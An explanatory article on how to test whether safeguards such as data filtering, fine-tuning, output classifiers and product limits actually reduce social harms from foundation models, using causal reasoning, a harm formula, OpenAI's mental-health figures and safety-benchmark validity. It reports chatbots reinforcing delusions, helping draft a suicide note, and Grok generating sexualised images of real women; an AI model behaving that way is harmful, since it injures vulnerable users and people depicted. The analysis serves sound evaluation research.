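# How to test whether technical safeguards reduce the social harms of foundation models

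## Foundation models, their social harms and the safeguards used against them

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains once on very broad data and that the developer or others then adapt to many tasks. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), choosing "foundation" to convey that such models are both central and unfinished. The best-known image generators and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on foundation models. European law uses "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

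Many products can share one foundation model, and the Stanford group warned that every model adapted from it inherits its defects. Developers respond with technical safeguards, which are changes to the data, the model, a filter or the product meant to reduce harm. These safeguards clearly change what models produce, but it is harder to establish whether they reduce harm to people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed survey of the science, judged it "often uncertain" how well current measures prevent harm.

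### From raw data to a product in use

Two kinds of organisation can install a safeguard. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls the developer of the general model its provider, and the maker of a product or service built on that model a deployer. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a company whose own app sends customers' questions to ChatGPT is a deployer. One firm can be both. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act instead defines a deployer as any body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and calls a firm that builds a system on somebody else's model a "downstream provider". A hospital that buys a chatbot from a software company is therefore a deployer under the Act, but under the paper's definitions the deployer is the software company. The paper's definitions suit the study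 of safeguards better because they separate organisations that can change the model from those that can change only what surrounds it.

Developers first gather text, images and sound, largely from the web, then clean the material and remove duplicates. The choice of data shapes the model. Many language models rely heavily on Wikipedia, where only 19 per cent of biographies are about women, according to a count cited by Davies and colleagues. Developers can also filter the data before training, using a program that scores each document for unwanted content, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. They drop the documents that score too high, so the model has less of this content to learn from. In collections this large, some unwanted content always gets through. Bengio and colleagues also saw signs that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon,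 than against simple ones, such as writing insults.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples, typically predicting a missing or following piece of each. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal from the examples but is not yet good at responding to what users want.

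Fine-tuning, a second and much smaller round of training, turns the base model into something like an assistant. The main safeguard at this stage is fine-tuning on preferred answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they rated highly. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on self-harm. The result can be no better than the ratings, and Bengio and colleagues describe human feedback as sometimes inconsistent or systematically flawed. Davies and colleagues object to training on "human values" at all, because values differ so much between individuals and cultures.

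A model such as GPT-5 becomes part of a product such as ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and software that checks content. That software includes an output classifier, a separate program that reads the model's answer, estimates whether it breaks a rule, and blocks it if the estimate passes a set threshold. A similar program may read the user's request. An output classifier can thus catch an answthat the model should have refused to give. OpenAI described this arrangement in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) and acknowledged weaknesses in its safeguards. Classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of what they read, and the model's trained behaviour could degrade in long conversations. A model might point a user to a suicide hotline early on but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

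Product limits restrict who can use a model, or how, without changing the model itself. Examples include age checks, reminders to take a break, paid access and parental controls, which OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI restricted image generation in its chatbot, Grok, to paying subscribers after users had made sexualised pictures of real women and children with it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A paywall reduces the number of people who can misuse a tool and presumably makes those who remain easier to identify, but it does not by itself prevent subscribers from making such pictures.

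Companies can continue monitoring a model while people use it. When someone appears to be planning to hurt others, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. Providers also use what they learn from monitoring to update the product, which returns the pipeline to fine-tuning.

Where a safeguard sits determines who can remove it. Classifiers and product limits sit outside the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are free to copy, can run it without them. Changes made by training are part of the weights, but they may not last. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a family of techniques for suppressing harmful knowledge in a finished model, and that filtering the pretraining data seems more durable. Deployers can add filters and limits but cannot change the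 data the model was trained on, and Davies and colleagues point out that a deployer who works hard to repair an inherited fault bears costs that less scrupulous competitors avoid. Most large developers combine several safeguards, hoping that one will stop what another misses, a strategy they call defence-in-depth. This makes testing harder, because a good result for the combination does not show which safeguard produced it.

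### Finding faults and fixing them

Companies often list red-teaming among their safeguards. In a red-teaming exercise, people or other AI models deliberately attack a system to see what harmful outputs they can draw from it. One crowd-sourced contest that Bengio and colleagues cite produced more than 60,000 successful attacks, but finding them did not itself make the models' users any safer. Unlike the other safeguards, red-teaming reduces harm only if someone acts on the findings, by retraining the model on the attacks, tightening a classifier or holding back a feature.

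*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a routine that separates measuring a harm from reducing it. Staff first map a type of harm, then measure it, then have outside experts review the definitions. In the fourth step they change the model or the product, and afterwards they measure again. A company may never reach the fourth step. Davies and colleagues recall that internal user studies at Facebook and Instagram found simple changes to engagement-driven feeds that could ease the effects on teenagers' mental health. The changes also lowered advertising revenue. The company never adopted them at scale, and it closed the teams that had done the research.

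### Who bears the harm

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas, ranging from discrimination to environmental harm, and marks each risk as observed or anticipated. A rougher division, by whether the harm falls on individuals, groups or institutions, is also useful for testing a safeguard because it determines whom the study has to examine.

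Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a harm to individuals. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, wrote of "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personas, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up intensive use reported lower well-being, a link explained mainly by less time spent with other people in person.

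That study cannot show which came first, because the researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey. People whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to the chatbot. The indirect effect through reduced time with other people was also small, at about 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers disagree even about what to call the condition. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports on a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds but no good evidence of true psychological attachment or behavioural addiction. Some users do experience distress, however. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes research in which some users grieved when a company updated their companion's personality. This evidence suggests that a safeguard that makes a chatbot less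 warm towards its users could hurt some of the people it is meant to protect.

Groups suffer harm when a system demeans people for what they are. The scholar Safiya Noble found that, between 2011 and 2013, Google Search completed questions about Black women with racist and sexist stereotypes and returned mostly pornography for the query "black girls". Foundation models learn from the same web and can pick up the same associations. A newer harm is sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help examine 20,000 of Grok's images and classed 65 per cent as sexualised, which suggests about 3 million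 of the 4.6 million images Grok made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. These figures count images, so they don't measure how many women were depicted or what happened to each of them.

Foundation models can also harm institutions. Suppose that a city housing office lets a chatbot draft its decisions, and busy caseworkers sign whatever it drafts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence of this tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. A tenant appeals against a refusal and asks for the grounds, but the caseworker can't give any because no official considered the file. The tenant has been denied a fair hearing, and the office can no longer answer for its own decisions. No filter would have stopped the office's letters, which were all courteous. Harms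 like this are one reason Davies and colleagues want social scientists involved in development.

### Harmful output and social harm

A harmful output is a response that breaks a stated policy, or that someone judges likely to cause harm. A social harm is a loss that people, groups or institutions actually suffer. One often occurs without the other, but with the Grok images they nearly coincide, because publishing such a picture itself injures the woman in it.

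A tester might run ten thousand prompts through a model overnight and get several hundred answers containing racist abuse, which a script counts and deletes before anyone reads them. The model has done badly on any measure of output, and the count may be a valuable warning, but those answers harmed nobody. A filter that blocked them all would therefore improve the score without preventing any harm that night.

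A reply can cause serious harm even if it contains no slur or forbidden instruction. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger, respond with friendly curiosity and so strengthen the belief. If the user then drives, the result could be fatal. Bad medical or legal advice given in a pleasant tone can cause harm in the same way.

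Policies also change without any change in the harms themselves. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025. A reply that reinforced someone's dependence would therefore have counted as a failure in those tests in November but not in September, even though its effect on that person would have been the same. The AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" by consequences such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, regardless of the wording of the output that led to them.

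Since losses are slow and expensive to observe, developers mostly measure something else in their place, called a proxy. After its October 2025 update, OpenAI reported that answers falling short of its standards on emotional reliance had dropped by about 80 per cent in real traffic. On a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from about 51 to 98 per cent, according to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, a technical document that accompanies the model. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, 42 per cent fewer undesired answers. These figures measure answers, not whether people became less dependent, saw their friends more or slept better. Showing that better answers lead to those outcomes would take separate evidence, which is scarce across the industry. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD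 analysis of 20 organisations in which few systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to outcomes in the world.

Even measuring users directly would not by itself show whether the safeguard worked. If fewer users showed signs of dependence six months after the update, the safeguard might be the cause, but newspaper stories might also have made users wary, or the most attached users might have left for a companion app with fewer safeguards. Distinguishing these explanations requires the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people over the same months had OpenAI changed nothing. No one can observe that directly, because those people did get the update. Investigators have to estimate it, usually from people who went without the safeguard and who resemble the first group closely enough for a fair comparison.

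## What it means to say that a safeguard reduced harm

A safeguard reduces harm if people suffer less with it than in the counterfactual. The difference between the two outcomes is the treatment effect, a term from medicine. Let Y equal 1 if a person comes to harm during a given month and 0 if not. The effect of the safeguard on that person is then

Y (with the safeguard) − Y (without the safeguard).

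A safeguard's effect on a person is their outcome with the safeguard minus their outcome without it, where 1 means harmed and 0 means unharmed. The difference is −1 for someone the safeguard protected, 0 for someone it didn't affect, and 1 for someone it harmed. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so investigators estimate the average difference over many people.

### The causal chain

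A safeguard affects people through a series of steps. It first changes the model's behaviour, such as how a chatbot replies when someone mentions suicide. This matters only if there is exposure, meaning that a person at risk receives the reply. The reply then has to change the individual outcome, perhaps by leading the person to ring a friend. Many individual outcomes together may produce a wider effect, such as a change in a country's suicide rate or in the workload of its crisis lines. Any of these steps can fail. For example, someone who receives a better reply that includes a helpline number may be no safer if they never call it.

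*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is an early statement of this idea and draws on safety engineering. Engineers handling hazardous materials in tightly controlled settings could check each component for faults and add up the results. That method fails where people and software interact freely, because the danger then depends on how the components combine. The paper therefore proposes evaluating AI systems at three layers, each of which adds context.

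At the capability layer, evaluators test the model and its parts, including training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system or see its output, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. With misinformation, for example, a capability test can reveal how often a model makes false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output as synthetic, so evaluators need to study people. Damage to public knowledge also depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. Some harms are too small to detect in any one user and become visible only at the systemic impact layer.

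Weidinger and colleagues called capability testing "critical, but insufficient". They collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023, and found that most tested capabilities and few tested human interaction or systemic impact.

The layers show evaluators where to look, but evidence from the upper two does not by itself establish a safeguard's effect. A survey might find that 5 per cent of a chatbot's users believe some false claim it made. That would be worrying evidence about people, but it would not show whether the figure would have been 4 or 10 per cent without the developer's safeguard.

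### A formula for expected harm

A short formula keeps the links of the chain apart:

H = N × e × r × h

H is the expected number of people harmed in a given period, such as a week. N is the number of users, and e is the share of them in a situation where a bad response could be dangerous. The rate r is the share of those people who get a bad response from the model. The term h is how much a bad response raises a person's chance of harm compared with a good one. N and e describe exposure, r depends on the model's behaviour, and h links responses to outcomes.

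In an invented example, a chatbot has a million users, of whom 0.2 per cent, or 2,000, are in a crisis in a given week. It answers 10 per cent of them badly, which makes 200 people, and each bad answer adds a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. The expected harm is two people a week. If a new safeguard cuts the share of people answered badly by 65 per cent, the expected harm falls to 0.7. But if the number of users and the share in crisis both double over the same period, expected harm changes by a factor of 2 × 2 × 0.35 = 1.4. It rises by 40 per cent, to 2.8 people a week, even though the model has become much better.

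Whether the safeguard failed in that case depends on why N and e grew. If both would have doubled anyway, harm would have reached eight people a week without the safeguard. The safeguard would then have prevented more than five of those cases, a 65 per cent reduction, even though the total rose. A company hides that rise if it reports only the fall in r, and critics who cite only the rise overlook the harm that would have occurred without the safeguard.

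The growth counts against the safeguard if the safeguard caused it. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and promised to notify parents about dangerous chats. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived. The institute feared that the product would give parents false confidence. If reassured parents allow more children to use ChatGPT, or watch them less closely, N or e will rise because of the safeguard.

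The formula also treats all bad responses as equally dangerous, but some carry much more risk than others. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 bad responses each add a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, and the other 100 each add a risk of 1 in 100. Together they produce about 1.09 expected cases of harm. A filter that blocks 650 of the lower-risk responses and none of the higher-risk ones cuts r by 65 per cent but expected harm by only about 6 per cent, because the average h of the remaining responses rises. Developers may well find the lower-risk responses easier to fix.

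Some harms do not show up in r. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a paper on assessing chatbots for mental health safety, describes compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people in conversations where "nothing overtly 'unsafe' is written". Someone who scored each reply in these conversations separately would record an r of zero.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

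OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, the source of the earlier figures on emotional reliance, is one of the most detailed accounts a provider has published of a safeguard's results. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work. The company changed ChatGPT's default model, expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. The report's main figures help estimate different terms of the formula.

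| What OpenAI measured | Result | Compared with | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in real traffic that fell short of its standards | 65 to 80 per cent fewer | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | r |
| Undesired answers in difficult conversations, as judged by clinicians | 39 to 52 per cent fewer | GPT-4o, an older model | r, in hard cases |
| Compliant answers in an automated mental health test | 92 per cent, up from 27 | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | r, in hard cases |
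| Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 per cent | No earlier figure | e |

The first three rows all concern r, but each measures a different quantity. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, OpenAI estimated that undesired answers fell by 65 per cent in real traffic, while clinicians found a fall of 39 per cent. In the automated test, failures fell by 89 per cent, from 73 to 8 per cent of answers. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the other two figures compare it with a version of GPT-5 that was less than two months old. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the choice of baseline and how much from the choice of conversations or judges.

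OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that staff built the new automated tests around cases that existing models were not yet handling well, and that language models graded the answers. A test made from a model's failures will give that model a low score, so the starting figure of 27 per cent partly reflects how OpenAI chose the questions. On an older test of self-harm instructions in the same document, the score rose much less, from 80.5 to 89 per cent. OpenAI also warned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

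The figures from real traffic avoid that problem but depend on finding the right conversations. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15 per cent) are in a suicidal crisis, a detector that is correct 99 per cent of the time, both for them and for everyone else, will flag 1,485 of them. It will also flag about 9,985 other users, so roughly seven in every eight people it flags will not be in crisis. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, and warned that small differences in method could noticeably change its estimates.

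People also disagree about which answers are bad. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two people labelling answers "desirable" or "undesirable" by coin toss would agree half the time, so this agreement is modest, and OpenAI called it "fair". Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts. They disagreed most about responses to users who were suicidal or might hurt themselves. In interviews afterwards, the researchers traced the disagreements to clinical training. Some clinicians put immediate safety first, while others give more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural background. Kiana Jafari, who led the study, thinks averaging their scores steers a model towards "no one's ideal at all".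 This suggests that a developer has several values of r, one for each clinical approach, and that a safeguard could lower one while raising another.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the prevalence figure of 0.15 per cent meant some 1.2 million people a week, as Wired calculated in *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs of…* (2025). By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). That growth in N would not cancel a 65 per cent fall in r, since N × e would have to grow almost threefold to do so. But the 2025 report gives only one estimate of e, so it does not show whether e changed.

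The report provides no evidence about h. OpenAI published no outcomes for any of the 1.2 million people, and Wired pointed out that better answers might not lead users to seek help sooner or behave differently. The public figures may also be selective. Steven Adler, who led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, has written that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them (quoted in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*, 2025).

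OpenAI's next major update dealt with danger that emerges gradually. A request that looks harmless alone can suggest danger after an hour of despairing messages. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect warning signs within a conversation. To connect them across separate conversations, the company introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that a specially trained model writes and the system keeps for a limited time. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of possible harm to others. In tests across several conversations, the gains on the default model of the time were 39 and 52 per cent respectively.

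This brings the measurement of r closer to how crises develop, but the percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI left out the starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement in safe responses could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, which cuts unsafe responses by a third, or a rise from 60 to 90 per cent, which cuts them by three quarters. OpenAI checked for one side effect and found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. As in 2025, the company tested responses but published no outcomes for users.

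### Test conditions and ordinary use

Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, which is how well a treatment works under controlled conditions, from effectiveness, which is how well it works in everyday practice. A drug may do well in a trial where nurses watch patients swallow each pill, but do poorly when patients forget to take it at home. Similarly, a safeguard that does well in testing can do poorly in everyday use, where people write in slang, return to a subject after three weeks, or phrase a question in a way that no tester thought of. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a query while preserving its meaning can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

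The best evidence of progress under test conditions comes from *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026), by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. It reports on more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 simulated users, many of them in crisis. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that clinicians had helped to define. Several older models reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 per cent of conversations, while the newest did so in about 2 to 36 per cent. Unlike in studies of natural conversations, every model was tested with the same simulated users, so differences between models could not come from differences between users.

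Some of the remaining failures are hard to count because the same response can be both helpful and harmful. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reported that such mixed responses are increasingly common in these tests. For example, a model may urge someone to seek support and then help write the farewell note. A grader who checks for a hotline number will pass that response, but one who checks for help preparing for death will fail it.

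Evidence from ordinary use is less encouraging, though it concerns health advice in general and not only crises. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI model from a different company scored the answers for risk, and about one conversation in five contained a high-risk answer. The share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. Some of the risk fell on people who had never used ChatGPT. For example, ChatGPT advised one parent against screening an infant who had been exposed to tuberculosis.

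That trend is not a treatment effect either, because people may have trusted improved models with harder questions. That would raise the share of risky answers even if each new model handled any given question better. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adjusted for the type of question and found the same pattern among people who had used successive models, but they concede that they cannot fully separate the effect of a model from that of the period in which people used it. Their scores, like Transluce's, measure risk in answers, not injury to users. The two studies are compatible, since models can get much better at handling obvious emergencies while the everyday medical advice that people act on gets no safer.

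### The average user and the worst off

Even a correctly estimated average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. In an invented example, a chatbot starts ending any conversation in which a user mentions suicide and displays a helpline number instead. Of a million users at risk, 900,000 have friends or doctors to turn to, and their chance of serious harm falls from 20 to 10 in 100,000. The other 100,000 have nobody, feel abandoned, and see their chance rise from 100 to 150 in 100,000. Total harm falls from 280 cases to 240. A study that reported only this 14 per cent reduction would miss the 50 per cent increase in risk among the most isolated users.

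Output tests can also miss harm, because the same answer may be safe for one person and dangerous for another. A fast that a healthy adult will tolerate could injure someone with an ulcer. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) took three leading models' answers to questions about health and money and had an AI judge rate their safety on a seven-point scale. The judge rated each answer once for a generic user and once for a person whose circumstances it was given. For people with several serious vulnerabilities, such as poverty combined with chronic illness, the scores fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with few vulnerabilities, the scores stayed level or rose.

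Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the gap would close if users mentioned their circumstances. They added up to five personal details to each prompt, choosing either those that users said they would disclose or those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither set fully closed the gap.

The donated chat histories show the same pattern among real people. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave the judge a profile built from each user's earlier conversations, it changed its rating to high-risk for about a quarter of the conversations it had rated low-risk. Ratings worsened most for fitness advice, which had looked among the safest. To know whether a safeguard protects vulnerable users, a provider therefore has to estimate its effect on them separately. The provider also has to decide in advance whether a gain for the majority could justify a loss for vulnerable users, a question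 that measurement can't settle.

### Can anyone measure rare harms directly?

Developers can reasonably defend the use of output rates. Suicide and psychosis are rare even among people at risk, so a trial would need a vast number of participants to detect a change. It would be hard to justify withholding a promising safeguard from suicidal users to create a comparison group. Outcomes may also occur months later, where the provider cannot see them. Simulated conversations are cheap and repeatable and, as Transluce points out, endanger no real person in crisis. On this view, the rate of bad responses is the only practical measure, and insisting on more would delay improvements.

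Output rates are the right tool for some decisions. A developer who discovers that a model is supplying instructions for suicide should stop this at once, without waiting for evidence that anyone has died. But although harm is hard to observe in practice, r does not measure it. A 65 per cent fall in r means a 65 per cent fall in H only if N, e and h would have been the same without the safeguard, and a company that claims such a fall in H should state that assumption and justify it.

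Besides counting deaths, investigators can ask consenting users whether they contacted a helpline, told a friend, kept a medical appointment or slept. These events are much more common than suicide, so a study of them needs far fewer people. They are still proxies, but they come later in the causal chain than the wording of a model's answer, and a safeguard that changes none of them is unlikely to save many lives.

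Researchers can also search existing records for evidence of serious harm. Fortune (2026) reported that a team at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the electronic health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. According to PsyPost, the search found 181 notes mentioning chatbots, concerning 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions (11 cases). Aarhus University, in *New research*, described these as only the tip of the iceberg, since a case enters the record only if somebody mentions the chatbot and a clinician writes it down. The study does not provide an estimate of h because it did not compare these patients with similar patients who did not use chatbots, and patients whose delusions were already worsening may have used chatbots more. But it shows that investigators can find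 people who may have been harmed without first counting bad answers.

Medicine faces the same problem with rare side effects, which trials before approval are often too small to reveal. Regulators therefore require pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that health advice from chatbots has no equivalent and propose donated conversations as a prototype. Their archive contains no health outcomes, but a future study could ask donors for permission to send follow-up questions or link their conversations to medical records. If a provider introduced a safeguard in some regions before others, investigators could then compare users' health outcomes between regions.

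## Whether safety benchmarks measure harm

Developers usually run safety benchmarks to estimate how often a model responds badly. A safety benchmark combines a fixed set of prompts with a method of scoring the answers, and the result is usually a single number, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused. OpenAI's compliance scores are an example. Whether a better score means less harm depends first on construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is said to measure.

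### From a concept to a score

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes the methods social scientists use to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as political ideology or socioeconomic status, and applies them to computer systems. It calls the thing to be measured a construct, and it traces many unfair systems to a mismatch between the construct and the measure used in its place. For example, American health providers used software to choose patients for extra care. The construct was medical need, but the software predicted each patient's future costs instead. Black patients made up only 18 per cent of the patients one such program selected. They had cost far less than white patients with similar needs, so more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed the problem.

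*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels: a background concept, a systematised concept, an instrument and a score. For hateful speech, the background concept is everything people mean by the phrase, including slurs, threats, cruel jokes and coded insults aimed at any group, and people disagree about what it covers.

The systematised concept is an explicit definition of the idea in terms of something observable. In a similar example about demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues pick three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to animals, objects or diseases. Evaluators of hateful speech could look for the same patterns.

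The instrument is everything used to do the counting, including the people or AI model reading the answers, their instructions, and the rule for combining their judgements. Applying it to a sample of answers produces the score. If readers find at least one of the patterns in 30 of 1,000 answers, the score is 3 per cent.

Mistakes can enter at every level. The definition above omits common slurs, and people with disabilities might object that it also omits text calling them "inspirational". A bug in the instrument could drop one pattern from the total. The sampled answers may not resemble those that users receive. The concept also changes. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the targets and coded meanings of hate speech shift in ways that a fixed dataset cannot reflect, so a valid test can become invalid over time.

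Wallach and colleagues criticise AI researchers for often going straight from the background concept to the instrument, without explicitly defining what they want to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers who had only a loose definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. An explicit definition would have let other people, including members of the groups concerned, dispute that choice without having to read code or annotation guidelines.

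All four levels in this example concern text, so even a perfect instrument would measure only harmful output. To measure the social harm, researchers would need a separate definition, perhaps of the distress or exclusion that readers experience, and a separate instrument.

### Three checks on a measure

Researchers can check an instrument's validity in several ways. Convergent validity means its scores agree with those from other validated measures of the same concept. Discriminant validity means its scores correlate with measures of different concepts no more strongly than the concepts themselves are related. Predictive validity means its scores predict something outside the test that should be related to the concept.

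A new measure of hateful speech should rank models in roughly the same order as an established one. It should distinguish hateful speech from other hostile language, since a model can be rude about a film without demeaning anybody. It should also predict events outside the test, such as how often users from the targeted groups complain or stop using the product.

Agreement between measures is reassuring only if at least one of them is sound. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Two tools that both use arrests to measure crime will probably agree, but both will count false arrests as crimes and miss crimes that led to no arrest. Safety benchmarks that use the same AI judge may likewise agree because they share its errors.

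Evidence of predictive validity bears most directly on harm, but it does not show that the behavior a benchmark measures causes the harm. Suppose models with high hateful-speech scores also attract the most complaints. Both might occur because careless companies neglect their filters and treat unhappy users badly. A filter that lowered the scores would then leave many of the complaints.

### Five benchmarks taken apart

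In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much a safety score depends on the benchmark used. They chose five benchmarks (HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions) whose harm categories all derive from the usage policies of major AI providers. If this shared origin were enough to make benchmarks agree, the five would give similar results.

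Each benchmark has a prompt set and a scorer, meaning an AI judge together with its instructions, scale and threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open models: four standard chat models, three altered to remove their refusals, and six that others had fine-tuned, some for fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer, so differences between scorers could not come from differences in the answers.

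The results for the ForbiddenQuestions prompts show how large those differences can be.

| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Unsafe rate for the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97 per cent |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer that does not refuse | about 45 per cent |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35 per cent |
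| HEx-PHI | Substantial compliance that violates a policy | about 29 per cent |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12 per cent |

A company could describe the same set of answers as 97 per cent unsafe or 88 per cent safe, depending on the scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general models to evaluate them, but leaves developers much discretion over prompts, scorers and thresholds. Readers also can't tell from the table which scorer is right. JailbreakBench's strict rule makes sense for bomb-making, where a vague answer helps nobody, but it would be a poor rule for a reply that encourages someone's delusion, because such a reply may do harm without containing any harmful detail.

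Across all the combinations, changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. But the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Either effect could be large enough to hide the improvement that a developer credits to a safeguard.

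JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent results across prompt sets. HarmEval's prompts, selected with an older toxicity detector, produced the most disagreement between scorers. Many of those prompts sound offensive but have no clearly dangerous answer.

The choice of instrument also changed how models ranked on safety, mainly in the middle of the table. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two of the models without refusals always ranked among the four least safe. But a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions depending on the combination, and a medical model moved across six. Deployers are usually choosing between models in this middle range, where a single benchmark is least dependable.

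Attempts to combine several benchmarks into one index have not solved the problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates how consistently models would rank against each other if the benchmark or the scaffold (the software that surrounds a model) changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only five models in the analysis, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to support using a single index to decide whether to deploy a model.

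### Agreement on fraud, disagreement on hate

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then checked each type of harm separately with the multitrait-multimethod test, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Suppose a school tests mathematics and history, each by written exam and by interview. Pupils' marks on the mathematics exam should agree more closely with their marks in the mathematics interview than with their marks on the history exam. If the marks on the two exams agree more closely, the exams may be measuring skill at taking exams.

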